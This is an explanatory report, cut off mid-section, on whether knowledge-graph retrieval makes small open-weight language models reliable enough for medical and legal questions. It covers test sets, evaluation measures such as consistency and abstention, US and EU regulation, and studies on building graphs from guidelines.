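# Does knowledge-graph retrieval make small open-weight language models reliable enough for medical and legal questions?

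## Knowledge graphs, small open-weight models and the questions put to them

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between named things, such as a drug that "treats" a disease. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers combine the two by looking up facts in a graph and giving them to the model with the question. This particularly interests hospitals, courts and law offices, because many of them cannot send their records to an outside company, and the models they can run on their own machines are small and get many facts wrong. Most experiments testing whether a graph can make up for those errors use exam questions and patient messages.

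### What a language model stores

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. According to *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), models are usually trained first on a very large body of text, then on instructions with sample answers, and then often with reinforcement learning, which shifts the output towards responses that people prefer. Nobody enters facts directly. The model learns a fact only to the extent that it helps predict text, and the fact is spread across many parameters, with no single record to check. In *MindMap*, Wen, Wang and Sun (2023) call such knowledge "implicitly stored" and object that nobody can validate it.

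The same process explains the confident errors called hallucinations. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program picks one of the likelier ones. If the model learned the right drug name only weakly in training, a plausible wrong name can take its place. The sentence has the same grammar and tone either way, so readers can't reliably spot the error from the wording.

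*ExplainCPE* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions from the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam, includes one about a 65-year-old woman having her second cycle of chemotherapy for breast cancer. The candidate has to pick which of five anti-nausea drugs she must not take. The official answer is metoclopramide, because of the breast cancer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave answers that read like a pharmacist's. ChatGPT chose ondansetron on the grounds that it is unsafe in liver disease and pregnancy, though the question mentions neither. GPT-4 chose metoclopramide but gave the patient's age as the reason.

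In this report, "small" means roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters, and "open-weight" means that the developer has published the parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. A small model has fewer parameters in which to encode its training text. It tends to retain facts that occur thousands of times in that text, but more easily loses a rare contraindication or an exception in a statute. On the 189 official exam questions in ExplainCPE, ChatGLM-6B, an open model with 6.2 billion parameters, got 29.1% right and GPT-4 got 75.7%, while blind guessing would get 20%. The gap can't be attributed to size alone because the two models differ in other ways, and small models have improved a good deal since 2023.

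### Why run a small model locally

Privacy is the most pressing reason to run a model locally. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinical systems with access to health records, scans or patient conversations must comply with laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, and that privacy constraints on health records call for secure local computation. Law offices owe their clients confidentiality, and courts may hold sealed files.

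Cost and control matter as well. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs*, compared six graph methods on nine test sets, and they name cost, privacy and the constraints of deployment as reasons to prefer an open model if outside knowledge can lift it far enough. Control is easy to underrate. The provider of a hosted model can change or retire it, and whatever testing a hospital did on the old version then no longer applies. Downloaded weights stay as they are until the hospital replaces them. (The two small models on which Yuan and colleagues chiefly relied, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old by now.)

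The size of model an institution can run depends mostly on the memory of its graphics card. Developers commonly publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes before it processes any text. Four-bit compression, also called quantisation, rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels and stores a scaling factor for each small block of parameters. The same model then needs about 3.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the scaling factors, and fits on an 8-gigabyte card sold for home computers. A model with 72 billion parameters needs about 36 gigabytes even after this compression.

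Rounding the weights usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The loss depends on the model and the compression method, so a score from the 16-bit version may not hold for the compressed copy on a clinic's desktop. Memory also limits how much retrieved material the system can add, because the graphics card has to hold the working data for the whole prompt alongside the model.

### Triples, paths and subgraphs

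Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of subject, relation and object. The fact that decides the chemotherapy question would be (metoclopramide, contraindicated in, breast cancer). A legal example is (monetary award, form of, state compensation), adapted from *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), a collection of questions from China's judicial exam.

Answering a question often takes more than one triple. Another question in JEC-QA depends on whether a company can commit bank fraud under Chinese criminal law. Article 194 covers bank fraud, and Article 200 sets fines for companies that commit the offences in Articles 192, 194 or 195. As triples, these are (Article 200, applies to companies that breach, Article 194) and (Article 194, covers, bank fraud). The answer requires both triples, which join at Article 194 to form a path, a chain of connected triples that leads from the company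 rule to the offence. A question that requires joining two or more facts in this way is called a multi-hop question.

A subgraph is a set of triples connected to the things named in a question. For the woman on chemotherapy, it might include the class, uses and contraindications of all five drugs, along with the symptoms and treatments of breast cancer. A subgraph is more likely than a single triple to contain the fact that decides the answer, but it also includes irrelevant facts.

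Knowledge graphs vary in size. Wen and colleagues built an English one with 5,802 triples and six kinds of relation, and a Chinese one with 506,490 triples and twelve kinds.

Knowledge-graph retrieval means finding the triples, paths or subgraphs relevant to a question and giving them to the model with the question, usually written out as text. In text retrieval, software indexes a collection of documents, finds the passages that seem to match the question, and adds them to the prompt. For the chemotherapy question, text retrieval might return a paragraph from a drug handbook that has one sentence on breast cancer among details of doses and side effects. Neither kind of retrieval has to change the model's parameters, so the fair baseline is the unaided model, meaning the same model given only the question.

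### Three tasks and six test sets

Most of the evidence comes from six collections of questions, and they set the model three rather different tasks.

Multiple-choice exam questions are the easiest to score, because a program can count the answers that match the key. The options also help the retrieval system by giving it specific entries to look up, such as the five drugs listed under a question.

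But exams differ in how much reasoning they require. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected MedQA from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and classified a sample of 100 questions from each. Of the American questions, 98 described a patient and required a conclusion such as a diagnosis or a treatment, compared with 25 of the mainland Chinese ones. The other 75 mainland Chinese questions tested a single piece of knowledge. In the judicial exam, Zhong and colleagues found that about two thirds of the questions built on a legal case needed multi-hop reasoning, compared with 8% of those about a legal concept. A method that looks up single facts well could therefore do well on one exam and poorly on another in the same field.

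The make-up of the question collections matters too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CMB*, assembled CMB-Exam from exams for physicians, nurses, technicians, pharmacists and students. Its graduate-entrance category includes political science, which a medical graph can't help with. In ExplainCPE, only 189 questions are official ones, from the 2020 and 2021 exams. The other 7,000 or so come from the internet and exercise books, so any study with a larger sample (Yuan and colleagues used 507) must draw partly on practice material. In JEC-QA, about half the questions have more than one correct option. A candidate who doesn't know how many to choose has 15 possible combinations, so blind guessing scores about 7% instead of 25%.

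Unlike a multiple-choice question, a single patient message calls for a free-text reply, which someone has to judge or compare with a reference answer. The patient may also leave out important details. The usual test is GenMedGPT-5K, in which a good reply names a likely disease, suitable drugs and further examinations. According to Yuan and colleagues, its conversations came from interactions between GPT-3.5 and a disease database, so neither the patients nor the doctors are real.

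In a consultation over several turns, doctors ask questions to find out what matters. *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (2023) lists this as a difference between doctors and the ChatGPT of that time, which usually did not ask questions back and so gave abstract replies of little use to the patient. Xu and colleagues still list clinically appropriate follow-up questions and coherence over a long conversation as open problems in 2026.

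The test set for this task is CMCQA, which Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *LingYi*, gathered from ChunYu, a Chinese website where patients consult doctors. Their system used a graph to decide what to ask next. It listed the diseases that shared a symptom with the patient, then asked about the symptom that occurred in most of them. Finished transcripts cannot fully test that skill, because researchers can compare a model's reply with the doctor's at the same point but cannot see how the patient would have answered a different question.

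| Test set | Source | Language | Question type | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical board exams and mock tests; 12,723 questions in the US part | English, with two Chinese parts | Four options, one correct | Medical knowledge; in the US part, mostly applied to a patient case |
| CMB-Exam | 280,839 questions from Chinese medical exams and coursework | Chinese | Four to six options, one or more correct | Knowledge across the medical professions, including traditional Chinese medicine |
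| ExplainCPE | Pharmacist licensing exam and practice books; over 7,000 questions | Chinese | Five options, with a written explanation | Knowledge of drugs, some calculation, quality of explanation |
| GenMedGPT-5K | About 5,000 machine-generated conversations | English | One patient message, free-text reply | Suggesting a disease, drugs and tests from a short description |
| CMCQA | 1.3 million real online consultations in 45 departments | Chinese | Dialogue over several turns, free-text reply | Replying suitably in the middle of a consultation |
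| JEC-QA | National judicial exam and practice websites; 26,365 questions | Chinese | Four options, one or more correct | Legal concepts and their application to cases |

Five of the six are wholly or partly in Chinese, and the only legal one concerns Chinese law. A British hospital or an American court would have to extrapolate from nearly all of these results.

### The hope

The argument for using a knowledge graph is that a model can read a fact it cannot recall. A 7-billion-parameter model that cannot recall the rule about metoclopramide and breast cancer may still pick the right option when the triple is placed directly above the question. If this holds in general, model size matters much less than it seems to, because the graph supplies the facts and the model only has to read and reason.

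A knowledge graph would have other advantages. When guidance on a drug changes, a pharmacist can correct one triple, whereas further training is expensive and, as Wen and colleagues note, can make a model forget what it had learnt. Staff can inspect the triples behind an answer. Triples are also short, which helps when a small model runs on a graphics card with little memory. Wen and colleagues add that models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

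The best argument for preferring a graph to ordinary text comes from multi-hop questions. Jin and colleagues gave their system 18 medical textbooks, and two doctors judged that the books contained enough to answer 88 out of 100 sampled American questions. But when doctors checked the 25 paragraphs that keyword search had ranked highest for each question, they found full evidence for only 24% of the questions and none for 68%. Search did badly on questions that required working out a diagnosis and then choosing a treatment, because the paragraphs it found tended to support only the diagnosis. A graph already links the disease to its treatments, so a system can follow that link to complete the second step. The comparison makes graphs look somewhat better than they should, because text retrieval has improved since the keyword search of 2020.

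Even when a knowledge graph supplies the relevant rule, the model has to apply it. In one JEC-QA question, a company has capital of 12 million yuan and unrecovered losses of 5 million. The law requires an extraordinary shareholders' meeting once losses reach a third of paid-up capital. A triple can supply that threshold, but the model must work out that a third of 12 million is 4 million and that the losses exceed it.

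The hope also depends on the graph containing the deciding fact and on retrieval finding it. Wen and colleagues complain that earlier methods often relied heavily on the graph being correct and ignored cases where it does not match the question. In such cases, a graph can do harm even if every statement in it is true. Suppose it contains (metoclopramide, treats, nausea) but nothing about breast cancer. The triple is true, but for the woman on chemotherapy it makes the one drug she must not take look safe.

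## Deciding what counts as reliable enough

A hospital or law office should write down its standard before testing, because someone who sees the results first can easily choose whichever measure came out best. The standard should cover accuracy, faithfulness to the retrieved facts, the severity of errors, consistency across repeated questions, and abstention, which means declining to answer and passing the question to a person. Many studies cover only some of these. D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) complain in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* that evaluations of these models often stop at accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

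### Accuracy, faithfulness and severity

Accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly. Faithfulness is agreement with the retrieved facts, and a faithful answer can still be wrong. For example, a model might recommend metoclopramide to the woman on chemotherapy because the only triple retrieved lists it as a treatment for nausea. In law, a model might repeat a filing deadline from the graph that parliament has since shortened. An answer can also be correct but unfaithful, if the model ignores a misleading triple and recalls the right rule from training.

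Faithfulness is still worth measuring because it helps a developer find the cause of a wrong answer. If the answer agrees with the triples, the problem is probably in the graph or the retrieval. If the prompt included the triple that settles the question and the answer contradicts it, a bigger graph won't help.

An error's severity depends on what happens when someone acts on the answer. Recommending a contraindicated drug can injure a patient and a wrong deadline can lose a client's claim, but a wrong approval year for a drug harms nobody and a lawyer can correct a misnumbered article in a minute. Exam scoring deducts one mark for each of these errors, so clinicians or lawyers have to define a severe error in advance and then label the wrong answers, ideally without knowing which system produced them.

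Even accuracy is hard to score automatically when replies are free text. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) used BERTScore, among other measures, to estimate how close five models' replies were in meaning to reference answers, and all five models scored between 0.84 and 0.85. A reply that names the wrong drug can resemble the reference in nearly every other word, so someone who knows the subject has to read at least a sample of the replies.

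### Fixed and broken answers

Take an invented example. A small model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly on its own and 650 with a knowledge graph, a gain of 5 percentage points. If E₀ is the number of errors without the graph and E₁ the number with it, then

relative cut in errors = (E₀ − E₁) / E₀ = (400 − 350) / 400 = 12.5%

This measure is useful for comparing models that start from different levels. A rise from 90% to 95% is also 5 points, but it halves the errors.

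Neither figure shows how many answers changed. Suppose the graph fixed 120 answers that the unaided model got wrong (12% of all questions) and broke 70 that it had got right (7%). With F for fixed answers, B for broken answers and n for all questions,

net gain = (F − B) / n = (120 − 70) / 1,000 = 5 percentage points

The system gets wrong nearly 12% of the questions that the model answered correctly on its own. Readers can't work out this number from a study that publishes only the two totals, 60% and 65%, because it could be anywhere from 0 to 350 questions.

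Broken answers matter most when the new errors are severe. If 3 of the 120 answers the graph fixed had been severe errors, and 8 of the 70 it broke now are, accuracy has improved but the total number of severe errors has risen by five. A hospital might reasonably decide that the gain in accuracy doesn't justify that increase.

The McNemar test checks whether a net gain could be chance. It ignores the questions that both versions get right or both get wrong, since these can't separate the two. If the graph made no real difference, each changed answer would be as likely to be broken as fixed, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

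χ² = (F − B)² / (F + B)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Here it is 50² / 190, or about 13.2, so chance is a poor explanation. But the same percentages on the 189 official questions in ExplainCPE would give about 23 fixed and 13 broken answers, and a value of only 2.8. When few answers change, an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities is safer than this approximation. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) applied the McNemar test to several small models, and most of the differences in accuracy on MedQA were not significant.

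### Asking the same question ten times

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next piece of text, and higher values make it more likely to choose others.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, tested 14 small models on the 1,273 test questions from a five-option version of MedQA. They asked each model every question ten times at each of three temperatures, and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. At the lowest temperature, 0.3, the models were consistent on 64% of the questions on average.

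| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medllama3-v20 | 0.3 | 73.6% | 96% | 75% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 71.7% | 88% | 74% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.7 | 70.1% | 60% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.3 | 51.2% | 72% | 53% |
| Granite 3.2-8b-instruct | 0.3 | 42.2% | 74% | 41% |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.3 | 37.1% | 75% | 34% |
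| BioMistral-7B | 0.7 | 32.9% | 34% | 20% |

A model's total score can stay stable even when its individual answers change between runs. At temperature 0.7, the accuracy of Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points across runs, yet the model was inconsistent on 40% of the questions. The changes in individual answers nearly cancelled out in the total, but that doesn't help a doctor who asks a question only once.

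The nine-out-of-ten rule is also more lenient than it looks. Pinhanez and colleagues chose it to match a machine that answers correctly 99% of the time. But a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would still pass on about 74% of questions, so some of the questions counted as "consistent" are answered less consistently than the 99% target.

Larger models seem to answer more consistently. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, three models of roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99% of questions at temperature 0.3, compared with 53% to 79% for three small general-purpose models. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training, which could explain part of the difference. They did not run the larger models on MedQA.

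Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the variation by making the model repeat its most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. Even at 0.3, medllama3-v20 gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 24% of the questions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* describes the same problem when the wording of the prompt changes. Gemma 2 had high consistency but low accuracy, and the paper describes such models as "reliably wrong". A test of a knowledge-graph system should therefore run repeated and reworded questions through the whole system, since rewording a question can also change which triples the system retrieves.

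### Accuracy against the share of questions answered

A system that abstains needs two figures, because either one alone is easy to improve:

share answered = questions answered / all questions

accuracy on answered questions = correct answers / questions answered

A system that answers only the ten easiest questions in a thousand may get them all right and be useless. Plotting accuracy against the share answered, for stricter and looser rules about when to abstain, shows what each improvement costs. (How to make a small model abstain is a matter for the design of the system.)

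The repeat trials give a rough example of what happens if a model abstains when its answers are inconsistent. At temperature 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B would give about 300 wrong answers per 1,000 questions if it answered everything. If it answered only where it was consistent, it would give about 130 wrong answers and pass 400 questions to a person. That more than halves the errors, but about one in five of the answers it gives would still be wrong, and someone would need time to answer the other 400 questions.

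The same rule doesn't work for weaker models. At temperature 0.7, BioMistral-7B answered 33% of all questions correctly but only 20% of those it answered consistently, so abstaining on the rest would lower its accuracy. Llama 1, the oldest model in the trials, was consistent on about a fifth of the questions and got almost none of those right. Guessing would have done better, so the scoring may have counted unreadable replies as identical answers.

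### How many clean answers rule out a severe error

A test may contain no severe errors even when their true rate is above zero. If severe errors occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. It drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n answers with no severe error, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

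Showing that the severe-error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 answers with no severe errors. If one severe error turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 4,700 answers. The usual test sets are too small for this. With no severe errors, the upper bound would be 1 in 63 on the 189 official ExplainCPE questions and about 1 in 420 on the MedQA test set.

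Asking 300 questions ten times each does not produce 3,000 independent answers, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* accounts for this by calculating its margins of error from resampled whole questions, with all their repeats. The test questions must also resemble the ones the model will get in real use, because testing on 3,000 exam questions only bounds the error rate on exam questions.

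Whether one severe error in 1,000 answers is good enough depends on how often people use the system and who checks its answers. At 200 answers a day, that rate means a severe error about every five days.

### Exam passes, practitioners and existing tools

The most familiar standard is an exam pass mark. Doctors in the United States take the three-step US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). According to USMLE's *Score Reporting* page, Step 1 is pass or fail, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge requires a score of 218, and Step 3 requires 200. These scores are on a three-digit scale, so a percentage on MedQA does not convert directly into a pass. AI researchers often use 60% correct as a rough equivalent. Pass marks also change. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) announced a rise from 214 to 218.

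China's national legal qualification exam replaced the judicial exam in 2018. Its usual pass marks are 180 out of 300 for the multiple-choice part and 108 out of 180 for the written part, or 60% on each. Scores on JEC-QA can't be compared directly with these pass marks, because that collection includes practice questions and leaves out the written part.

Passing such an exam does not qualify a system to advise patients or clients. For a person, the exam is one check among several. A new doctor, for example, has also examined patients under supervision and can later lose the licence. Examiners can infer a good deal from a person's score because people who know the textbook answer have usually learned related skills too, such as noticing that a patient has left something out. A model may give the textbook answer without having those skills, or may have met the question in training. A pass mark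 near 60% also allows many errors, however serious. Medllama3-v20 scores 73.6%, well above that mark, but gets 24% of the questions wrong almost every time.

Practitioners' scores on the same questions are a more demanding standard. Zhong and colleagues reported that skilled people scored 81% on JEC-QA and unskilled people scored 64%. But a lawyer at work can look up the statute or ask a colleague, so a fair comparison would let practitioners use their normal reference works.

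For an institution deciding whether to install a system, the most useful comparison is with the best tool already available. A pharmacist may already have an interaction checker and a searchable drug handbook, and a lawyer may have a commercial research service, though those services make errors too. A system that outperforms the unaided model shows that the graph helps, but the pharmacist may still be better off with the handbook. A sensible standard would require the new system to be more accurate than the existing tool and to keep severe errors below a fixed limit.

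### What American and European rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which clinical decision support software a 2016 law excludes from that category. The law sets four criteria for exclusion, none of which is an accuracy threshold. The most relevant criterion here is that professionals must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it (quoted by the law firm Covington in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Showing the retrieved triples could help meet this criterion if the answer is actually based on them. A system that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exclusion.

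Under its revised January 2026 guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, according to *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence, even though the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

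The European Union's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these include medical devices with AI that need an outside conformity assessment. In the Commission's examples for courts, a system that analyses the facts of a case and suggests how the law applies to them is high-risk, while a keyword search of a case database is not. A graph system that proposes an outcome based on the facts of a case would therefore be high-risk. The Act's wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems for judicial authorities and for alternative dispute resolution, so a law office's own research tool falls outside this category.

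These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes courts and to 2 August 2028 for the group that includes medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

*Article 15* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. A hospital could also ask them to report broken answers and consistency across repeated questions.

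Human review is a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 14* text. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Answers that are faithful to the graph but wrong are the hardest for them to catch. A doctor who checks the metoclopramide recommendation against the triple on the screen will find that they match, and will notice the error only by knowing or looking up what the graph left out.

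## Choosing or building the graph

A graph can correct an answer only if it contains the deciding fact. Suppose a small model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, and the graph contains the deciding fact for half of all questions. If the model is equally accurate on those questions and the rest, the graph can help with half of the 40% the model gets wrong. Even perfect retrieval and reading would then raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

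A hospital or law office can estimate a graph's coverage of its questions before it builds anything else. A pharmacist or lawyer takes 100 real questions, writes down the fact that decides each one, and looks for those facts in the graph. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out a graph with poor coverage.

### Public medical graphs

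The quickest option is to download an existing graph. PrimeKG, which researchers at Harvard published in 2023, combines 20 databases. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, connects the names that different medical vocabularies use for the same thing. SPOKE, from the University of California, San Francisco, is far larger. It has about 42 million entries and 160 million relations, according to *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026).

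| Graph | Size | Main content | Access | Gaps for clinical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeKG | About 129,000 entries, 4 million relations | Diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms, including which drugs treat or are unsafe in which diseases | Free download, but some source databases set their own terms | Drug–disease triples leave out dose and patient group |
| UMLS | Over 3 million concepts from more than 180 vocabularies | Names, synonyms and classifications | Free licence, with extra conditions for some vocabularies | Few detailed treatment rules |
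| SPOKE | About 42 million entries, 160 million relations | Genes, proteins, compounds, diseases and drugs from over 40 databases | Public website and query interface | Much of it serves laboratory research |

A graph's size is a poor guide to whether it covers the facts a task needs. A large graph of genes and proteins helps a laboratory look for new uses of old drugs, but it doesn't help a pharmacist check a dose. UMLS is probably most useful for matching synonyms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". If a hospital queries a graph online, it sends terms from patients' questions to someone else's server and loses some of the privacy of running a local model.

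Legal teams will usually have to build their own graph, since statutes differ between jurisdictions and change often.

### Extracting a graph from guidelines

In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they built a graph from the text of Chinese diabetes guidelines. Software cut the guidelines into 1,905 passages of about 300 characters and gave each one an identifier. Three large models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus) then extracted triples from every passage, 94,987 in total after exact duplicates were removed. Software proposed names that might mean the same thing, and experts decided which to merge. After expert review and standardisation, 15,636 triples remained, each with the identifier of the passage it came from. Only 937 of these had been found by all three models, so a single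 model would have missed many.

Merging relation names needs an expert because software compares them largely by spelling and by which things they connect, so it can mistake "suitable for" and "not suitable for" for synonyms. Hu and colleagues kept such opposites separate, but they merged "may lead to" with "leads to", which records a possible complication as certain.

Checking matters even more when the guideline changes. For the 2024 edition, the team extracted triples again with a partly different set of models, and experts found 859 of a sample of 1,888 wrong. Software had also scored each triple against a schema, a set of rules about which kinds of things a relation may connect. Even in the best-scoring class, only an estimated 47.6% of triples were correct. A schema can reject "fever treats metformin" because a symptom can't treat a drug, but it would accept the false triple "metformin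 treats fever" because a drug can treat a symptom.

The final graph had 34,672 triples, so the new edition added about 19,000, most of which no expert had checked. If these resemble the labelled sample, thousands of them are wrong. Hu and colleagues keep doubtful triples in the graph, but give each triple a quality score and use it to rank what the system retrieves. On 301 questions, this ranking cut the share of answers that left out the required fact from 8.3% to 5.0%, a difference of about ten questions. The test favoured the system, because the team wrote the questions from facts already in the graph, and GLM-4-Plus helped extract the triples, wrote the answers and judged them.

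(A graph extracted from exam questions carries a different risk, since it may contain the answers to the test.)

### How a true sentence becomes a false triple

Of the 859 wrong triples, 58% contradicted the source passage or had no support in it. Another 21% named the wrong entity, 11% used an imprecise relation and 3% reversed the subject and object. The remaining 57 triples, or 6.6%, left out a condition from the source passage. These are hard to spot because the passage seems to support them.

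Take a sentence based on European prescribing information, where GFR measures how well the kidneys filter blood and a healthy value is above 90:

> Since late 2016, adults with a GFR of 30 to 44 may take metformin at up to 1,000 mg a day, but those with a GFR below 30 must not take it.

| What extraction loses | Triple in the graph | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | (metformin, suitable for, adults with GFR 30–44) | The model supports 2,000 mg a day, twice the limit |
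| Patient group | (metformin, maximum daily dose, 1,000 mg) | A patient with healthy kidneys gets too little |
| Negation | (metformin, suitable for, adults with GFR below 30) | The model recommends a drug the patient must not take |
| Date | (metformin, contraindicated in, adults with GFR 30–59), from an older leaflet | A doctor withholds a drug that the current rules allow |

Statutes lose exceptions in the same way. "Claims expire after three years, except claims by minors" can become (claims, expire after, three years).

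One remedy is to give the rule its own entry and attach every condition to it: (rule 12, drug, metformin), (rule 12, patient group, GFR 30–44), (rule 12, maximum daily dose, 1,000 mg), (rule 12, valid from, 2016). The system then has to retrieve all four triples together, because any one alone is useless or misleading. A simpler remedy is to show the model the original passage next to the triple. When Hu and colleagues asked which drugs patients with high uric acid should use with caution, the graph search returned two drug classes. A guideline passage added a distinction missing from the search results, between caution for these patients and a ban for patients with gout.

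### How extraction quality and unit size affect answers

In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) tested how much graph construction matters by changing one part at a time. Their medical graph came from 1,500 research abstracts in which human annotators had already marked the chemicals, the diseases and which chemicals cause which diseases. They generated 384 questions from these annotations, such as which chemicals cause a given heart defect. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the score was the share of correct items that appeared in them. Some questions had more than 100 correct items, which partly explains the low scores.

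With the best settings for everything else, the human triples gave a score of 56.7%. When GPT-4o-mini extracted the triples from the same abstracts, the score fell to 28.0%. (One passage in the paper attributes the 56.7% to small extraction models trained for the task, but the tables show that it came from the human triples.) Part of this drop is due to the test, because its questions came from the human triples and that graph therefore had complete coverage.

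The size of the retrieved unit mattered just as much. The team compared large clusters of related entries, single entries with their direct neighbours, and single triples. To turn each unit into text, they compared a summary by GPT-4o-mini with a plain list filled in from a template.

| Unit | Average number of entries | Score with model-written summaries | Score with plain lists |
|---|---|---|---|
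| Cluster | 9.6 | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| One entry with its neighbours | 4.9 | 33.5% | 56.7% |
| Single triple | 2.0 | 24.7% | 28.6% |

In a large cluster, the fact that answers the question is hard to pick out from the others, while a single triple lacks the related facts that a multi-hop question needs. The plain lists did better than the summaries because they include every triple, whereas the summaries left some out and sometimes added false ones. Filling in the template for the lists also took less than a second, compared with 46 minutes to write summaries for all the clusters. This is probably the study's most useful result for a hospital with one graphics card.

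Small open-weight models were not much worse than larger ones at extracting triples. When the same model extracted the triples and wrote the summaries, Llama-3.1-70B scored 21.1% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored 16.9% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.8%. All four scored well below the 33.5% achieved with human triples and GPT-4o-mini summaries.

### A 7-billion-parameter model as the extractor

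*RAGU* (Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) argues that extraction doesn't need a large model, because the model only has to understand the text it is given, not recall facts. In the RAGU system, the model first lists the things a passage mentions, and the software checks them against a fixed set of types. The model then looks for relations only between things on that list. Afterwards the software groups duplicate entries, and the model merges their descriptions.

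The team also trained its own 7-billion-parameter extractor, Meno-Lite-0.1. On a Russian extraction test, it scored 12.5% higher in relative terms than Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times its size. Its training data included other texts from the same collection as the test, which probably helped.

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) compared RAGU with two other graph systems, HippoRAG 2 and LightRAG, on the 2,062 questions in the medical part of GraphRAG-Bench. The table gives their correctness scores, out of 100, when Meno-Lite built all three graphs and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers.

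| Task | RAGU | HippoRAG 2 | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 54.2 | 72.4 | 26.2 |
| Complex reasoning | 53.7 | 68.4 | 20.2 |
| Summarising | 64.1 | 65.0 | 22.6 |
| Creative writing | 59.0 | 56.9 | 14.4 |

The choice of extractor made little difference within RAGU, where models from 3 to 14 billion parameters scored within two points of one another on each task. The choice of system mattered far more. RAGU scored 18 points below HippoRAG 2 on single facts, the task closest to a pharmacist's question. Yet RAGU retrieved more of the relevant evidence (up to 84%, against 76% or less for the other systems), so finding the evidence did not guarantee a correct answer.

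The wording of the prompt also affected scores. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, RAGU's score with Meno-Lite rose from 54.5 to 72.8 when the prompt asked for a single short answer. Plain text retrieval reached 71.7 with the same prompt, so the graph added about one point.

These results seem to conflict with those of Nishida and colleagues, who found that extraction quality matters a great deal. One likely reason is that their answering model saw only text made from the graph, so it could not recover a lost fact. RAGU can also return the original passages, which can help a model make up for a bad triple. Nishida and colleagues also compared models with human annotators, while Komarov and colleagues compared models only with one another. Neither study had a small model write the answers.

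Komarov and colleagues put the cost of extraction with a local model on a rented graphics card at about $0.001 per document, or $100 for 100,000 documents. They estimate that the same job would cost $10,000 with GPT-4o in Microsoft's graph system.

### A graph of the institution's own records

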